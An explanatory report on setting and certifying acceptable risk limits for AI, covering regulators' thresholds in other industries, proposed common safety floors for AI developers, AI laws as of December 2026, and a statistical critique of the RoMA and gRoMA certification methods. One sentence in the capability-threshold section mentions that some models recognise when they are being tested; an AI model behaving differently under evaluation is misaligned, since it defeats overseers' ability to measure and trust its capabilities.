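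Requiring a model to pass every test means that more good models fail by chance. If a model has a 90% chance of passing each of three independent tests, it has only a 73% chance of passing them all. Larger test samples reduce this problem. Another option is to use the lowest component as the overall score. Sokolov and colleagues show that the usual intervals for this score become unreliable when two components are nearly tied for lowest, and they recommend looking at the components' own intervals in that case.

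Setting a separate minimum for each measure also requires value judgements, but these are easier to debate. A bank, a regulator and a consumer group can argue about how accurate a credit model must be without having to agree on how much extra accuracy would make up for a loss of robustness. A composite score could still help a buyer choose among systems that meet every minimum.

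## Choosing an acceptable level of risk, and what laws now require

Every minimum score or maximum failure rate in a standard reflects a decision about how much harm is acceptable, and test data cannot settle that question. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) reviewed how regulators of nuclear plants, aircraft, ships and rockets choose their limits. Some regulators looked at the risks people already accept in everyday activities such as driving. A few, notably in shipping, systematically weighed costs against benefits. Most seem to have copied a limit from another industry or country.

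### Limits for one person and for many

An individual criterion limits any one person's chance of dying. Britain's nuclear regulator considers a risk to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 for each year a plant operates, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. Between those figures, the operator must make the risk "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), which typically means adding safety measures until the next one would cost grossly more than it is worth. Critics find ALARP vague and think it can stifle innovation, but it gives operators a reason to keep reducing risk after they have met the upper limit. Many other regulators use 1 in a million, perhaps because they copied one another.

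In 1986, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission adopted the goal that the risk of dying in a reactor accident, for someone living near a plant, should be no more than 0.1% of their risk of dying in other kinds of accident. Americans' risk of accidental death was about 5 in 10,000 a year, so the goal comes to 5 in 10 million a year. The Commission uses its safety goals mainly to decide whether plants in general need new requirements.

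A product with millions of users can nearly meet a limit on each user's risk and still kill or permanently injure many people. In the made-up risk table for the medical chatbot, 1 in 10 million conversations ends in death or permanent injury. Someone who has 20 conversations a year runs a yearly risk of 2 in a million, just above the level that Britain's nuclear regulator calls broadly acceptable. But the chatbot has 365 million conversations a year, so it would cause 36 or 37 such cases.

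Societal criteria cover accidents that kill several people at once. Regulators often draw them as a line on an F–N diagram, which plots the yearly frequency, F, of accidents that kill at least N people against N. A plant's curve, which is Kaplan and Garrick's risk curve with deaths as the loss, must stay below the line.

The slope of the line depends on how much worse the regulator considers one big accident than several small ones. In 2001, Britain's Health and Safety Executive proposed treating an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site as intolerable if its frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. Analysts often extend this point to other numbers of deaths with the line F = 0.01/N. The Netherlands has used a steeper line, F = 0.001/N², as a guide for sites that hold dangerous substances.

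| Deaths in one accident | Highest yearly frequency, British line | Highest yearly frequency, Dutch line |
|---|---|---|
| 10 or more | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 2.5 million |
| 100 or more | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million |
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1 billion |

Along the British line, accidents that kill 10 to 100 people add as much to the expected number of deaths as accidents that kill 100 to 1,000. Along the Dutch line, the larger accidents add only a tenth as much, because the regulator tolerates so few of them.

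Countries disagree widely about these limits. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable frequency of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million a year for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to 1 in 100 billion a year for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland. The limits cover different activities, but this can hardly explain a 100,000-fold difference. A regulator that borrows a limit from another field for AI could therefore find precedents for very different figures.

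Whoever sets a limit on AI risk would also have to decide what it covers. US rules for rocket launches used to allow a risk of 30 in a million each from debris, toxic gas and blast. Regulators later replaced these with one limit of 1 in 10,000 for all three together, which is about the same total. If they had applied the old figure to the total, they would have unintentionally made the rule three times as strict. The US nuclear goals of 1983 also specified an area, considering individuals within 1 mile of a plant and the population within 50 miles, but an AI company's users and victims could be anywhere.

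F–N lines would suit an AI system that could cause a single disaster, such as a power grid failure, but not the medical chatbot, whose victims die one at a time in separate places. A standard for the chatbot would need to limit its total expected harm or set a maximum failure rate that falls as its use grows.

### Setting risk against benefit

Medical regulators accept larger risks when patients have more to gain. ICH M7, an international guideline on drug impurities, generally limits an impurity that can damage DNA to 1.5 micrograms a day in medicines taken for life. This corresponds to an extra lifetime cancer risk of no more than 1 in 100,000. For treatments of a month or less, the limit is 120 micrograms a day, because the total dose is still small. The guideline does not apply to drugs for advanced cancer, because the disease is a much greater danger to those patients than the impurities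 are.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once set a statistical limit on risk for new diabetes drugs. Its 2008 guidance told companies to compare how often heart attacks, strokes and similar events happened to patients on the drug and to patients in a control group. The decision depended on whether the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates was within the limit.

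| Upper end of the interval | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or more | The evidence does not support approval |
| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | The FDA can approve the drug, but the company generally has to run another trial |
| Below 1.3 | The company generally needs no further trial |

The stricter limit requires far more evidence. If a drug has no effect on the heart, a trial needs about 120 of these events for a 90% chance of ruling out a ratio of 1.8, and about 610 to rule out 1.3. The two stages let patients have a promising drug while the company collected the rest of the evidence. The FDA withdrew the guidance in 2020, after large trials did not find the increase in heart risk it was designed to detect. It is still a good model for an AI standard because it specified the harm, the comparison, the confidence level, the limit and the consequence of each result.

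A ratio was suitable for these drugs because diabetes patients have a well-known and fairly high risk of heart disease. Koessler and colleagues recommend that limits for AI use absolute increases, since a 5% rise in heart attack deaths is far worse than a 5% rise in shark attack deaths. For cyberattacks and other dangers that existed before AI, they would usually limit only the increase that AI causes.

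A limit on the risk a model adds requires a baseline, which could be a world without AI or the present world, in which rival companies already offer similar models. Every company would prefer the second, because its own product then adds very little risk. But if they all use it, each company can meet the limit while the total risk keeps rising.

Benefits are even harder to measure. To decide how much benefit should offset the risk of one death, shipping regulators looked at aviation, which has good statistics and an excellent safety record, and used airlines' revenue to estimate the benefit. Koessler and colleagues doubt this would work for AI, since a company's revenue may not reflect the value of a scientific discovery. Revenue would also be a poor guide for the medical chatbot, which might save lives even if it were free to use.

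### Risk thresholds and capability thresholds

A risk threshold limits the probability or amount of harm, whereas a capability threshold limits what a model can do. Koessler and colleagues also discuss compute thresholds, which depend on the amount of computation used to train a model. Compute is easy to measure but a very imperfect guide to risk, so they would use it only to identify models that need a closer look.

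A company could use a risk threshold directly, by estimating the harm from each new model and comparing it with the limit. This is the usual method in other industries. Or it could use the threshold indirectly, by working out which capabilities would push the harm above the limit and then testing new models for them.

Suppose a government will accept up to $20 million a year in extra harm from ransomware attacks on clinics. Experts estimate how much harm a model would add, depending on the hardest hacking task it reliably solves.

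| Time the hardest task would take a skilled person | Extra harm per year |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | $5 million |
| 4 hours | $15 million |
| 8 hours | $60 million |

The company sets its capability threshold at four hours. When it trains a new model, its testers only have to find out whether the model solves tasks above that threshold. If it does, the company must add safeguards before releasing the model.

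Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. They see several advantages in having a risk threshold. It concerns the harm people care about, and it can use the same unit for different dangers, so a company doesn't spend heavily on a small risk and neglect a large one. It also lets the company find the cheapest way to meet it. If the company sets the threshold before estimating the risk, it cannot decide afterwards that whatever it found was acceptable.

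They would not let risk thresholds decide cases, mainly because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. A strict limit would also tempt companies to produce low estimates. Regulators could counter this by checking the estimates, or by requiring companies to have a different assessor estimate each step of a scenario, so that no single assessor can easily manipulate the overall estimate.

Indirect use still relies on unreliable estimates. If the experts' figures in the example are three times too low, a model at the four-hour threshold adds $45 million a year, and the company breaks the government's limit while passing every test. The advantage is that experts can make these estimates once, carefully and in public, instead of in the weeks before a launch. The approach also assumes that capability tests are trustworthy, which was safer to assume in 2024 than it is now that some models recognise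 when they are being tested.

Koessler and colleagues propose that both kinds of threshold should inform decisions but not determine them. Crossing a risk threshold could, for example, oblige a company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests. This seems sensible while the estimates are poor, but a threshold that never forces a decision gives the public little protection. The FDA's rule offers a compromise. It stops a product above one figure and requires more evidence above a lower one.

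### A common floor for AI companies

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 companies promised to define the thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. The thresholds they have published are hard to compare. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) examined the thresholds of three leading developers in July. For cyberattacks, Google DeepMind's threshold referred to additional expected harm "at severe scale", OpenAI's described what a model can do, and Anthropic had none.

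Anterola and colleagues propose a minimum threshold, with a shared way of measuring it, that companies could make stricter but not weaker.

| Danger | What the floor measures | Proposed floor |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | How often a model completes a simulated attack | Any rate above zero |
| Biological weapons | How much a model raises the probability that an attack succeeds | None yet, though a doubling is one possibility |
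| Automated AI research | The speed of AI progress | Five times the earlier trend for at least three months |

For cyberattacks and biological weapons, they start from the expected harm that AI adds, which they estimate with SaferAI's method. They then multiply that harm by a factor for how the company releases the model. The factor is 1 if anyone can use the model through the company's servers, lower if only approved customers can, and possibly higher if anyone can download it.

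Their cyber example puts the world's losses from cybercrime at $500 billion a year, with a 90% range of $100 billion to $1 trillion, and assumes how much Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would add to them. Under these assumptions, public access would add $67.9 billion in harm a year. To bring that below $1 billion, Anthropic would have to reduce exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access, for example by checking customers' identities and blocking dangerous requests.

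Anterola and colleagues emphasise that the $67.9 billion figure is an illustration. If the world's losses were only $100 billion, the figure would fall to about $13.6 billion, still far above $1 billion. But this check varies only the baseline, and the share that AI adds is also an assumption. About $50 billion of the total comes from phishing and other low-skill attacks, and the calculation leaves out how AI helps defenders against them.

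A model reaches the proposed cyber floor if it completes all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network, at least some of the time, with a budget of 100 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes). The floor does not depend on the dollar figures above. It fixes the token budget because models succeed more often when they can work for longer. None of the tested models released up to February 2026 completed the attack. Of two models released in April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10 trials and Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 6 of 10. GPT-5.5 crossed a threshold in OpenAI's policy, and the company introduced safeguards and a scheme for trusted users. Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold. Under a common floor, both models would have triggered stronger safeguards.

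The statistical rule for this floor needs more work because it lets one lucky run decide the result, which it should prevent. The rule counts a success rate as above zero if the lower end of its exact confidence interval is above zero, but this is true whenever a model succeeds even once. With 1 success in 10 trials, for example, the 95% interval starts at 0.25%.

A dangerous model can also fail every trial by chance. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 60% chance of failing all ten trials. Anterola and colleagues list success rates of less than 5% for models that failed every trial, but ten failures in ten trials give a 95% upper bound of 26%. A tester would need 59 trials without a success to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 5%. A rule that put the burden of proof on the developer would use the upper bound instead of the lower one.

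Models have advanced since April, so all the leading ones have probably passed this floor. Anterola and colleagues also suggest higher levels, for finding software flaws without human help and for breaking into well-defended targets, and these now matter more.

They could not set a floor for biological weapons because there are practically no past attacks from which to estimate a baseline, and no test is at once difficult enough for current models, accepted by several companies and relevant to every stage of an attack. Wording was not the obstacle, since the three companies' lower thresholds are already similar and all concern help for people with limited training or resources. A model that gives excellent information may also add little risk if the practical stages remain hard, because the probability of success is the product of the probabilities of all the stages.

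They provisionally suggest a floor that a model reaches when it roughly doubles the probability of success, with most of the increase in the practical stages. Anthropic has used a doubling as a warning sign in its own trials. Participants' scores were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic gave no confidence intervals for these small trials, so it is unclear whether the true ratio for Claude Opus 4.5 is below 2.

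Anterola and colleagues treat automated AI research differently because they see no way to model its harm, which has no particular victim, method of attack or precedent. The danger is that faster progress would make every other risk grow more quickly than the defences against it, and make new models harder to understand and control. They therefore measure the speed of progress.

They compared the thresholds of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to find a speed of progress that all three companies had in effect accepted. OpenAI's threshold refers to progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. Anthropic's refers to progress at twice the expected rate, which the company explains as two years' progress in one. Five times the normal rate for three months gives 12 extra months of progress ((5 − 1) × 3), and so does twice the normal rate for a year ((2 − 1) × 12). Google DeepMind's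 threshold mentions only a substantial acceleration, so it is compatible with either.

The proposed floor uses the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. If Cₙ is the score of a company's newest leading model, released at time tₙ, and Cₘ is the score of an earlier one, the rate of progress is

r = (Cₙ − Cₘ) / (tₙ − tₘ)

The company crosses the floor if r is at least five times its earlier trend and the two releases are at least three months apart. Anthropic's score rose from 145 with Claude Opus 4.5 to 161 with Mythos Preview 134 days later, a rate of 43.6 points a year. That is 2.7 times the earlier trend of 16.4 points a year, so Anthropic did not cross the floor with Mythos Preview.

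Because the rule requires a factor of five, it can miss larger gains that are spread over more time. Progress at three times the trend for a year would give 24 extra months, twice as many as the floor implies, without reaching the required factor. A limit on the extra months gained would catch both short, fast accelerations and longer, slower ones. A company also crosses the rule's threshold only after the acceleration has happened, and crossing it can't show whether AI or extra computing power was the cause. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress may justify more safeguards whatever causes it.

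### What a numerical limit can hide

Lawmakers have increasingly treated AI harms as risks to measure and reduce. Kaminski, in *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), accepts that this approach may be a good enough fit but warns of its side effects. One is that harms that are easy to count take priority over those that are not. For example, regulators can measure losses from identity theft, but not the loss of dignity or autonomy that can follow from a breach of privacy. According to work Kaminski cites, the US nuclear regulator refused to consider terrorist attacks because it could not quantify the risk.

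Averages can also hide higher risks to some people. Regulators have often judged acceptable risk by its effect on an average person, usually an adult white man, and a limit that protects him may not protect everyone else. The medical chatbot, for example, could meet its overall limit but fail much more often with people writing in a second language.

Kaminski's other main criticism is that a technical calculation can conceal a political choice, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner called the "science charade". For example, when US officials had to decide how much of a cancer-causing chemical to allow in food, they needed a way to apply results from animals to people. They chose a safety factor of 100, based more on intuition than on science. Few outsiders can spot a choice like this, so voters have little chance to object.

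Koessler and colleagues reply that AI companies already make such choices whenever they release a model. A published limit at least shows the public what the choice was. The factor of 100 supports this reply as well as the criticism, because scientists later examined the number and showed how it departed from scientific practice, which they could not have done with an unwritten judgement inside a company.

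Publishing the limit does not reveal the judgements in the estimate that a company compares with it. In the cyber example, the result for approved customers depends heavily on the factor for restricted access, which Anterola and colleagues chose without citing a source. A standard should therefore require companies to publish their assumptions as well as their totals, and to show how much the totals change when the assumptions change.

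Publishing a number also doesn't address harms that nobody can measure. Kaminski points out that risk regulation tends to assume a technology will go into use once its makers have fixed it, and usually provides no compensation for injured people. Bans, liability and a right to challenge a decision can fill these gaps without a risk estimate. The EU's AI Act already prohibits some uses of AI and requires risk management for others.

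### What the rules specify in December 2026

None of the main laws and official frameworks for AI sets an acceptable probability of harm.

| Instrument | Status | Number | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Most rules apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | None | In outline, with the provider choosing metrics and thresholds |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force | An amount of training compute, not of risk | In outline |
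| EU code of practice for general-purpose models | In use, voluntary | None | Yes, with the company setting its own risk tiers |
| EU technical standards | One published, others in development | None so far | For quality management only |
| California's SB 53 | In force | A size of harm, without a probability | The company writes its own |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | A size of harm, without a probability | The company writes its own |
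| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | In use, voluntary | None | General steps, with no specific way to set a limit |
| White House accord | Signed, voluntary | None so far | None so far |

The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to reduce the remaining risk until they judge it acceptable. They must also test each system against predefined metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. This is similar to the procedure for the medical chatbot, with a defined failure and a maximum rate, but the provider chooses both. One company could set its threshold at 1 failure in 1,000 conversations and a rival at 1 in 100,000.

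The EU has also delayed these rules. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the rules were due to apply. Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as the credit models that banks use, now have until 2 December 2027 to comply. AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules has until 2 August 2028. This later date would probably apply to the chatbot if it counted as a medical device.

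Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A company that follows one of the EU's harmonised standards is presumed to comply with the matching part of the Act, so the standards could make "acceptable" measurable. The European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline its research service updated in October, records that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first standard under the Act in October 2026, on quality management in organisations that provide AI systems. It can help a company organise its work, but it does not specify how often a product may fail.

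For general-purpose models, the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer then has to assess and reduce that risk, but the Act sets no limit on how much is acceptable. The code of practice provides more of a method. Companies that sign it define tiers for each major risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do, and decide in advance what they will accept. They may add estimates of risk but do not have to. Koessler and colleagues recommended roughly this approach, but with a risk threshold to justify the tiers. The European Commission had not requested harmonised standards for these models by October, and following the code does not bring the presumption of compliance that following a standard would.

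California's SB 53 comes closer to setting a numerical threshold. It defines a catastrophic risk as the risk of contributing materially, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. A developer has to treat such a risk seriously if it is "foreseeable and material", but the law doesn't specify whether that means a probability of 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. Britain's Health and Safety Executive used almost the same number of people for industrial sites and also set a frequency of 1 in 5,000 a year.

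SB 53 requires developers to write and publish their own safety frameworks and to report serious incidents. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting the law into practice, describes this as trusting companies to design their own risk management while public bodies check their claims. The aim is to collect evidence for later laws, which is reasonable while nobody knows the right limit. But as Anterola and colleagues note, the state can penalise a company for breaking its own framework, not for having a lax one. New York's RAISE Act uses the same severity figures and a similar approach, and Illinois has adopted a comparable framework.

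NIST's voluntary framework recommends that organisations decide how much risk they will tolerate. It does not set a level for them, and Koessler and colleagues found that it gives little guidance on how to choose one.

The White House accord, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump in September, may soon become more specific. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. An auditor can check whether a company has followed its controls, but cannot judge whether the remaining risk is too high unless the standards also set a limit on risk.

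Britain has no law on the safety of the most advanced models. In November, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, listed ten gaps in the country's arrangements. The first was that Britain has not defined acceptable harms or risk thresholds. The committee wants the government to define them, with advice from researchers, and answer to Parliament for its decisions. It also recommends legal powers to examine models and stop their release, without which a threshold would have little force.

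A limit set by an elected government addresses Kaminski's worry about hidden choices better than one set by companies or technical committees, because voters can remove a government that chooses badly. Ministers would still have to decide what the limit applies to. If they applied the figure of 1 in 5,000 a year for an accident that kills 50 people to each AI company separately, ten companies could all comply while the country faced a risk of about 1 in 500 a year.

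## Certifying that a system stays below a set limit

A system's failure rate in testing can differ by chance from its true rate. The cautious rule is therefore to pass a system only if the upper confidence bound on its failure rate is at or below the limit. Judging by the estimate alone passes too many systems whose true rate is above the limit.

Suppose the limit for the medical chatbot is 5 failures in 10,000 conversations, and the test covers 10,000 conversations. If the chatbot passes whenever its observed failure rate is within the limit, one with a true rate of 8 in 10,000 has a 19% chance of passing, because up to five failures are allowed. Requiring the 95% upper confidence bound to be below the limit would allow at most one failure and reduce that chance to 0.3%.

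Regulators do not always apply the cautious rule. *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* describes an AI test for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that had to detect more than 85% of cases. It detected 87.2%, and the FDA authorised it. The 95% confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the test would have failed a rule that required the lower end to reach 85%. Only 198 participants had the disease. At the same detection rate, the trial would have needed roughly 900 such patients to meet that rule.

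### Wrongly passed and wrongly failed systems

A test can pass a system that exceeds the limit or fail one that stays below it. The confidence level caps the probability of the first error, while the probability of the second depends mostly on the sample size. The next table applies the 95% rule to the chatbot, with the same limit of 5 in 10,000.

| Conversations tested | Most failures allowed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 10,000 | If it is 3 in 10,000 | If it is 5 in 10,000 |
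|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | 0 | 55% | 17% | 5% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 74% | 20% | 4% |
| 20,000 | 4 | 95% | 29% | 3% |
| 40,000 | 12 | Over 99.9% | 58% | 4% |
| 100,000 | 38 | Over 99.9% | 94% | 5% |

A chatbot whose failure rate is above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing, however small the test. But a small test is also likely to reject a good chatbot. A chatbot with a true failure rate of 3 in 10,000 is well within the limit, yet it fails a test of 10,000 conversations four times out of five. Raising the confidence level to 99% would mean allowing no failures in that test, which would cut the chatbot's chance of passing from 20% to 5%.

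This gives developers a reason either to run larger tests or to build systems that are much safer than the limit requires. A regulator who wants to avoid rejecting useful products can set acceptable rates of both false approvals and false rejections in advance, for example by choosing a test that a system at half the limit would usually pass.

### Levy and Perl's two stages

In April 2026, Levy and Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem published *Bounding the Black Box*, which turns this rule into a procedure for certifying AI systems before release. They aim to supply the measurable limit that AI laws lack and a way to test whether a system stays below it.

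In the first stage, a public authority sets δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure. It also sets the operational domain, which is the range of inputs and conditions that the certificate covers. The domain is described with ε, the amount by which an input may vary. A camera's input might vary through glare or noise, and a chatbot's through different phrasing. Levy and Perl compare δ to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in return for mobility.

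In the second stage, the developer runs a statistical test, and the system passes only if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than δ. The tester needs the system's outputs but not its internal workings, so an outside body can repeat the test with the same δ and ε. A failed repeat would invalidate the certificate, whereas no test could refute a document that describes a company's safety process.

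Separating the stages has the usual advantages of setting a public limit in advance. It is harder to tell whether the tests Levy and Perl chose for the second stage can support the limits they have in mind.

### How RoMA and gRoMA work

Levy and Katz (2021) designed the first test, RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment), for networks that sort images into categories. RoMA measures how often small random changes to a single image would make the network misclassify it.

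1. Make many randomly altered copies of the image, with no change larger than ε.
2. Run the network on each copy and record the highest confidence it gives to any wrong category.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, using the Anderson–Darling test. If they do not, transform them and check again. If they still do not, stop without a result.
4. Use the fitted curve to calculate the probability that a score exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 60%.

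The transformation in the third step is the Box–Cox formula, which replaces each score x with

(x^λ − 1)/λ, or ln x if λ = 0

and software picks the λ that brings the scores closest to a normal curve.

In one example, Levy and Katz made 10,000 randomly altered copies of an image. The highest confidence in a wrong answer averaged 0.499 across the copies, with a standard deviation of 0.059. The threshold of 0.6 is about 1.7 standard deviations above the average, and about 4% of a normal curve lies beyond that point. They report a robustness score of 95.91%, the probability that a random change does not cause a confident mistake.

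The 60% threshold is separate from the acceptable failure rate, although Levy and Perl use δ for both. Under it, RoMA ignores a wrong answer given with 50% confidence. Levy and Katz reason that a safety-critical system should warn its operator when its confidence is that low. This makes sense when the operator has time to respond, but less sense for an automatic brake.

A RoMA score covers only inputs close to a single image. Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz (2023) extended the method to a whole category in *gRoMA* by running RoMA on a sample of the category's images, averaging the scores and adding a margin of error. They tested 100 images in each of ten categories, and the averages ranged from 99.52% for cats and ships to 99.91% for aeroplanes.

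The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent values between 0 and 1, the probability that the true average exceeds the sample average by e or more is at most

exp(−2ne²)

With 100 images and 99% confidence, the margin e is about 0.15, or 15 percentage points. Levy and colleagues aimed for a margin of 5 points and reported a very small chance of exceeding it. They obtained this result by replacing the limits of 0 and 1 with a range of five standard deviations either side of their sample's average. Hoeffding's inequality requires limits that no value can cross. A sample cannot establish such limits, because an unusually fragile image that it missed could lie far outside the range. Even if the 5-point margin is right, a score of 99.91% is compatible with a failure rate of about 5%.

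### Where the aviation limit comes from

Levy and Perl take their example of δ from aviation, where the limit for a catastrophic failure is 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, per flight hour. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, traces the number to Concorde. In the 1960s, British officials put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. That gave a target of 10⁻⁷ for all systems together. They assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred possible catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share of the target, or 10⁻⁹.

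Engineers show that an aircraft meets this limit by calculating from the failure rates of its parts, not by flying it for a billion hours. A catastrophe normally requires several parts to fail. If two parts fail independently, each about 3 times in 100,000 hours, both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. The FAA also forbids designs in which any single failure would be catastrophic, and it warns that meeting the number is not enough.

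According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022), the aviation software standard DO-178C prescribes how to develop and check code, with more rigour where an error would do more damage, but does not assign software a failure rate. Aviation is therefore a good precedent for setting a numerical limit in public but a poor one for verifying a limit of 10⁻⁹ by testing software.

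### How many tests one in a billion would take

Levy and Perl write that Hoeffding's inequality lets a developer calculate in advance how many samples are necessary to certify 10⁻⁹ with 99% confidence. If no test fails, the margin e must be no larger than δ, so

n = ln(100)/(2δ²) = 4.605/(2 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 2.3 × 10¹⁸

At a thousand tests a second, this would take about 73 million years.

The exact binomial bound, which gives the rule for a run of clean tests, needs far fewer:

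n = ln(0.01)/ln(1 − 10⁻⁹) ≈ 4.6 billion

That would take 53 days at the same speed. The results differ because Hoeffding's inequality covers any values between 0 and 1, including widely scattered ones, and its margin shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n. When there are no failures, the exact bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

| Limit | Clean tests needed, exact bound | Clean tests needed, Hoeffding |
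|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 459 | 23,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4,600 | 2.3 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 46,000 | 230 million |
| 1 in a million | 4.6 million | 2.3 trillion |
| 1 in a billion | 4.6 billion | 2.3 × 10¹⁸ |

Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's bound is "notoriously conservative" and could force developers to abandon safe models. They present this as necessary for a guarantee, but when each result is simply a pass or a failure, the exact bound gives the same guarantee and is much less conservative.

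gRoMA gives each image a robustness score rather than a pass or failure. A narrower range of possible scores would reduce the number of images needed. But to reach 10⁻⁹ with a practical sample, the tester would already have to know that hardly any image has a failure probability much above 10⁻⁹, which is what the test is meant to determine.

### Relying on the shape of the curve

RoMA can estimate the probability of a rare failure from samples that contain none, by extending a normal curve. On such a curve, a score with a 10⁻⁹ chance of being exceeded lies six standard deviations above the average. A sample of 1,000 altered images rarely contains a score much more than three standard deviations above the average, so the normality test checks the middle of the curve and provides almost no evidence about the tail, where the rare failures lie.

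Like forecasts of a chatbot's rare failures, the curve cannot reveal a separate kind of fault that is missing from the sample. Levy and Perl admit that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, so an unsafe system can pass certification.

The estimate would be rough even if the curve were exactly normal. With 1,000 samples, chance errors in the average and standard deviation could turn a true probability of 1 in a billion into an estimate anywhere from about 0.2 to 5 in a billion. RoMA reports a single figure without this range.

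Levy and Perl's main evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from *Towards Robust LLMs*, in which Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025) compared it with Exact Count. Exact Count is an algorithm that divides up all the possible inputs to a small network and calculates the exact share that break a safety rule. It finished on six networks, and RoMA's scores were within one percentage point of the exact results on all of them.

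| True failure rate | RoMA's estimate |
|---|---|
| 10.60% | 9.64% |
| 20.88% | 20.76% |
| 50.33% | 50.48% |
| 55.44% | 54.44% |
| 68.20% | 67.94% |
| 95.35% | 95.41% |

These networks have failure rates from 10% to nearly 100%. An error of one percentage point is ten million times the aviation limit of 10⁻⁹, so it doesn't show that RoMA is accurate near that limit. RoMA also slightly underestimated the failure rates of four of the six networks. Exact Count ran out of time on all five networks in the comparison from ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system, so there were no true values to compare with RoMA's estimates. Levy and Perl nevertheless name these small networks as an example of what the exact method can handle.

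### The automatic brake and its risk budget

Levy and Perl illustrate the whole procedure with a car's automatic emergency brake, which uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. They set δ at 10⁻⁹ per hour of operation and treat it as a budget to divide among different causes of failure:

P_total ≈ Σ ωᵢ × P(failure | εᵢ) ≤ δ

Here εᵢ is one kind of disturbance and ωᵢ is how often the car encounters it. The paper lists glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise in the sensor. The only number it gives for the frequencies or budgets is a weight of 1 for noise, because noise is always present. The other figures below are invented.

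| Disturbance | Share of driving time | Failure rate allowed | Part of the budget used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glare | 10% | 3 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.3 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Scratched lens | 1% | 20 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Sensor noise | 100% | 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ | 0.5 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Total | | | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |

The budget is useful because it lets a regulator accept a higher failure rate in rare conditions and shows engineers where to improve the system. But it depends on accurate estimates of how common each condition is. If scratched lenses were five times as common as assumed, they would use up the whole budget by themselves. The sum also omits failures that occur only when the sun shines on a scratched lens.

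The units do not match either. The limit is per hour, but gRoMA estimates a probability per altered image, and Levy and Perl compare the two directly. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, give the conversion. If a system handles K inputs per hour and may fail with probability P over t hours, the allowed failure probability per input is

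p = −ln(1 − P)/(Kt)

A braking system that processes ten images a second handles 36,000 an hour, so a limit of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour is equivalent to about 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁴ failures per image. Showing with 99% confidence that the system meets this limit would take 166 trillion tests without a failure. A system with a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per image would fail about once every 28,000 hours, 36,000 times as often as the limit allows.

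This conversion treats every wrong image as a failure and every image as independent. A real braking system may combine several images before it acts, and consecutive images are nearly identical, so the true relationship between wrong images and failures could be quite different. A certificate would have to specify that relationship.

Levy and Perl's example also includes no test images, failure rate or upper bound for any brake, so nobody yet knows whether a real one would pass. They call the example a "structured proof-of-concept" and name certification of a real system as an immediate priority. They also write that the example validates the method under realistic industrial conditions, but it cannot do that without results.

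### Failures outside the test

gRoMA runs RoMA only on images that the network classifies correctly to begin with. The network in the 2023 study had an accuracy of 93.7%, so the scores leave out roughly the 6% of images that it got wrong without any disturbance. If those images stay wrong when altered, the overall failure rate is nearly 7%, whereas the robustness scores imply less than 0.5%. For the brake, the missing cases include every pedestrian whom the network overlooks in perfect conditions. A certificate would need to add that error rate to the one gRoMA measures.

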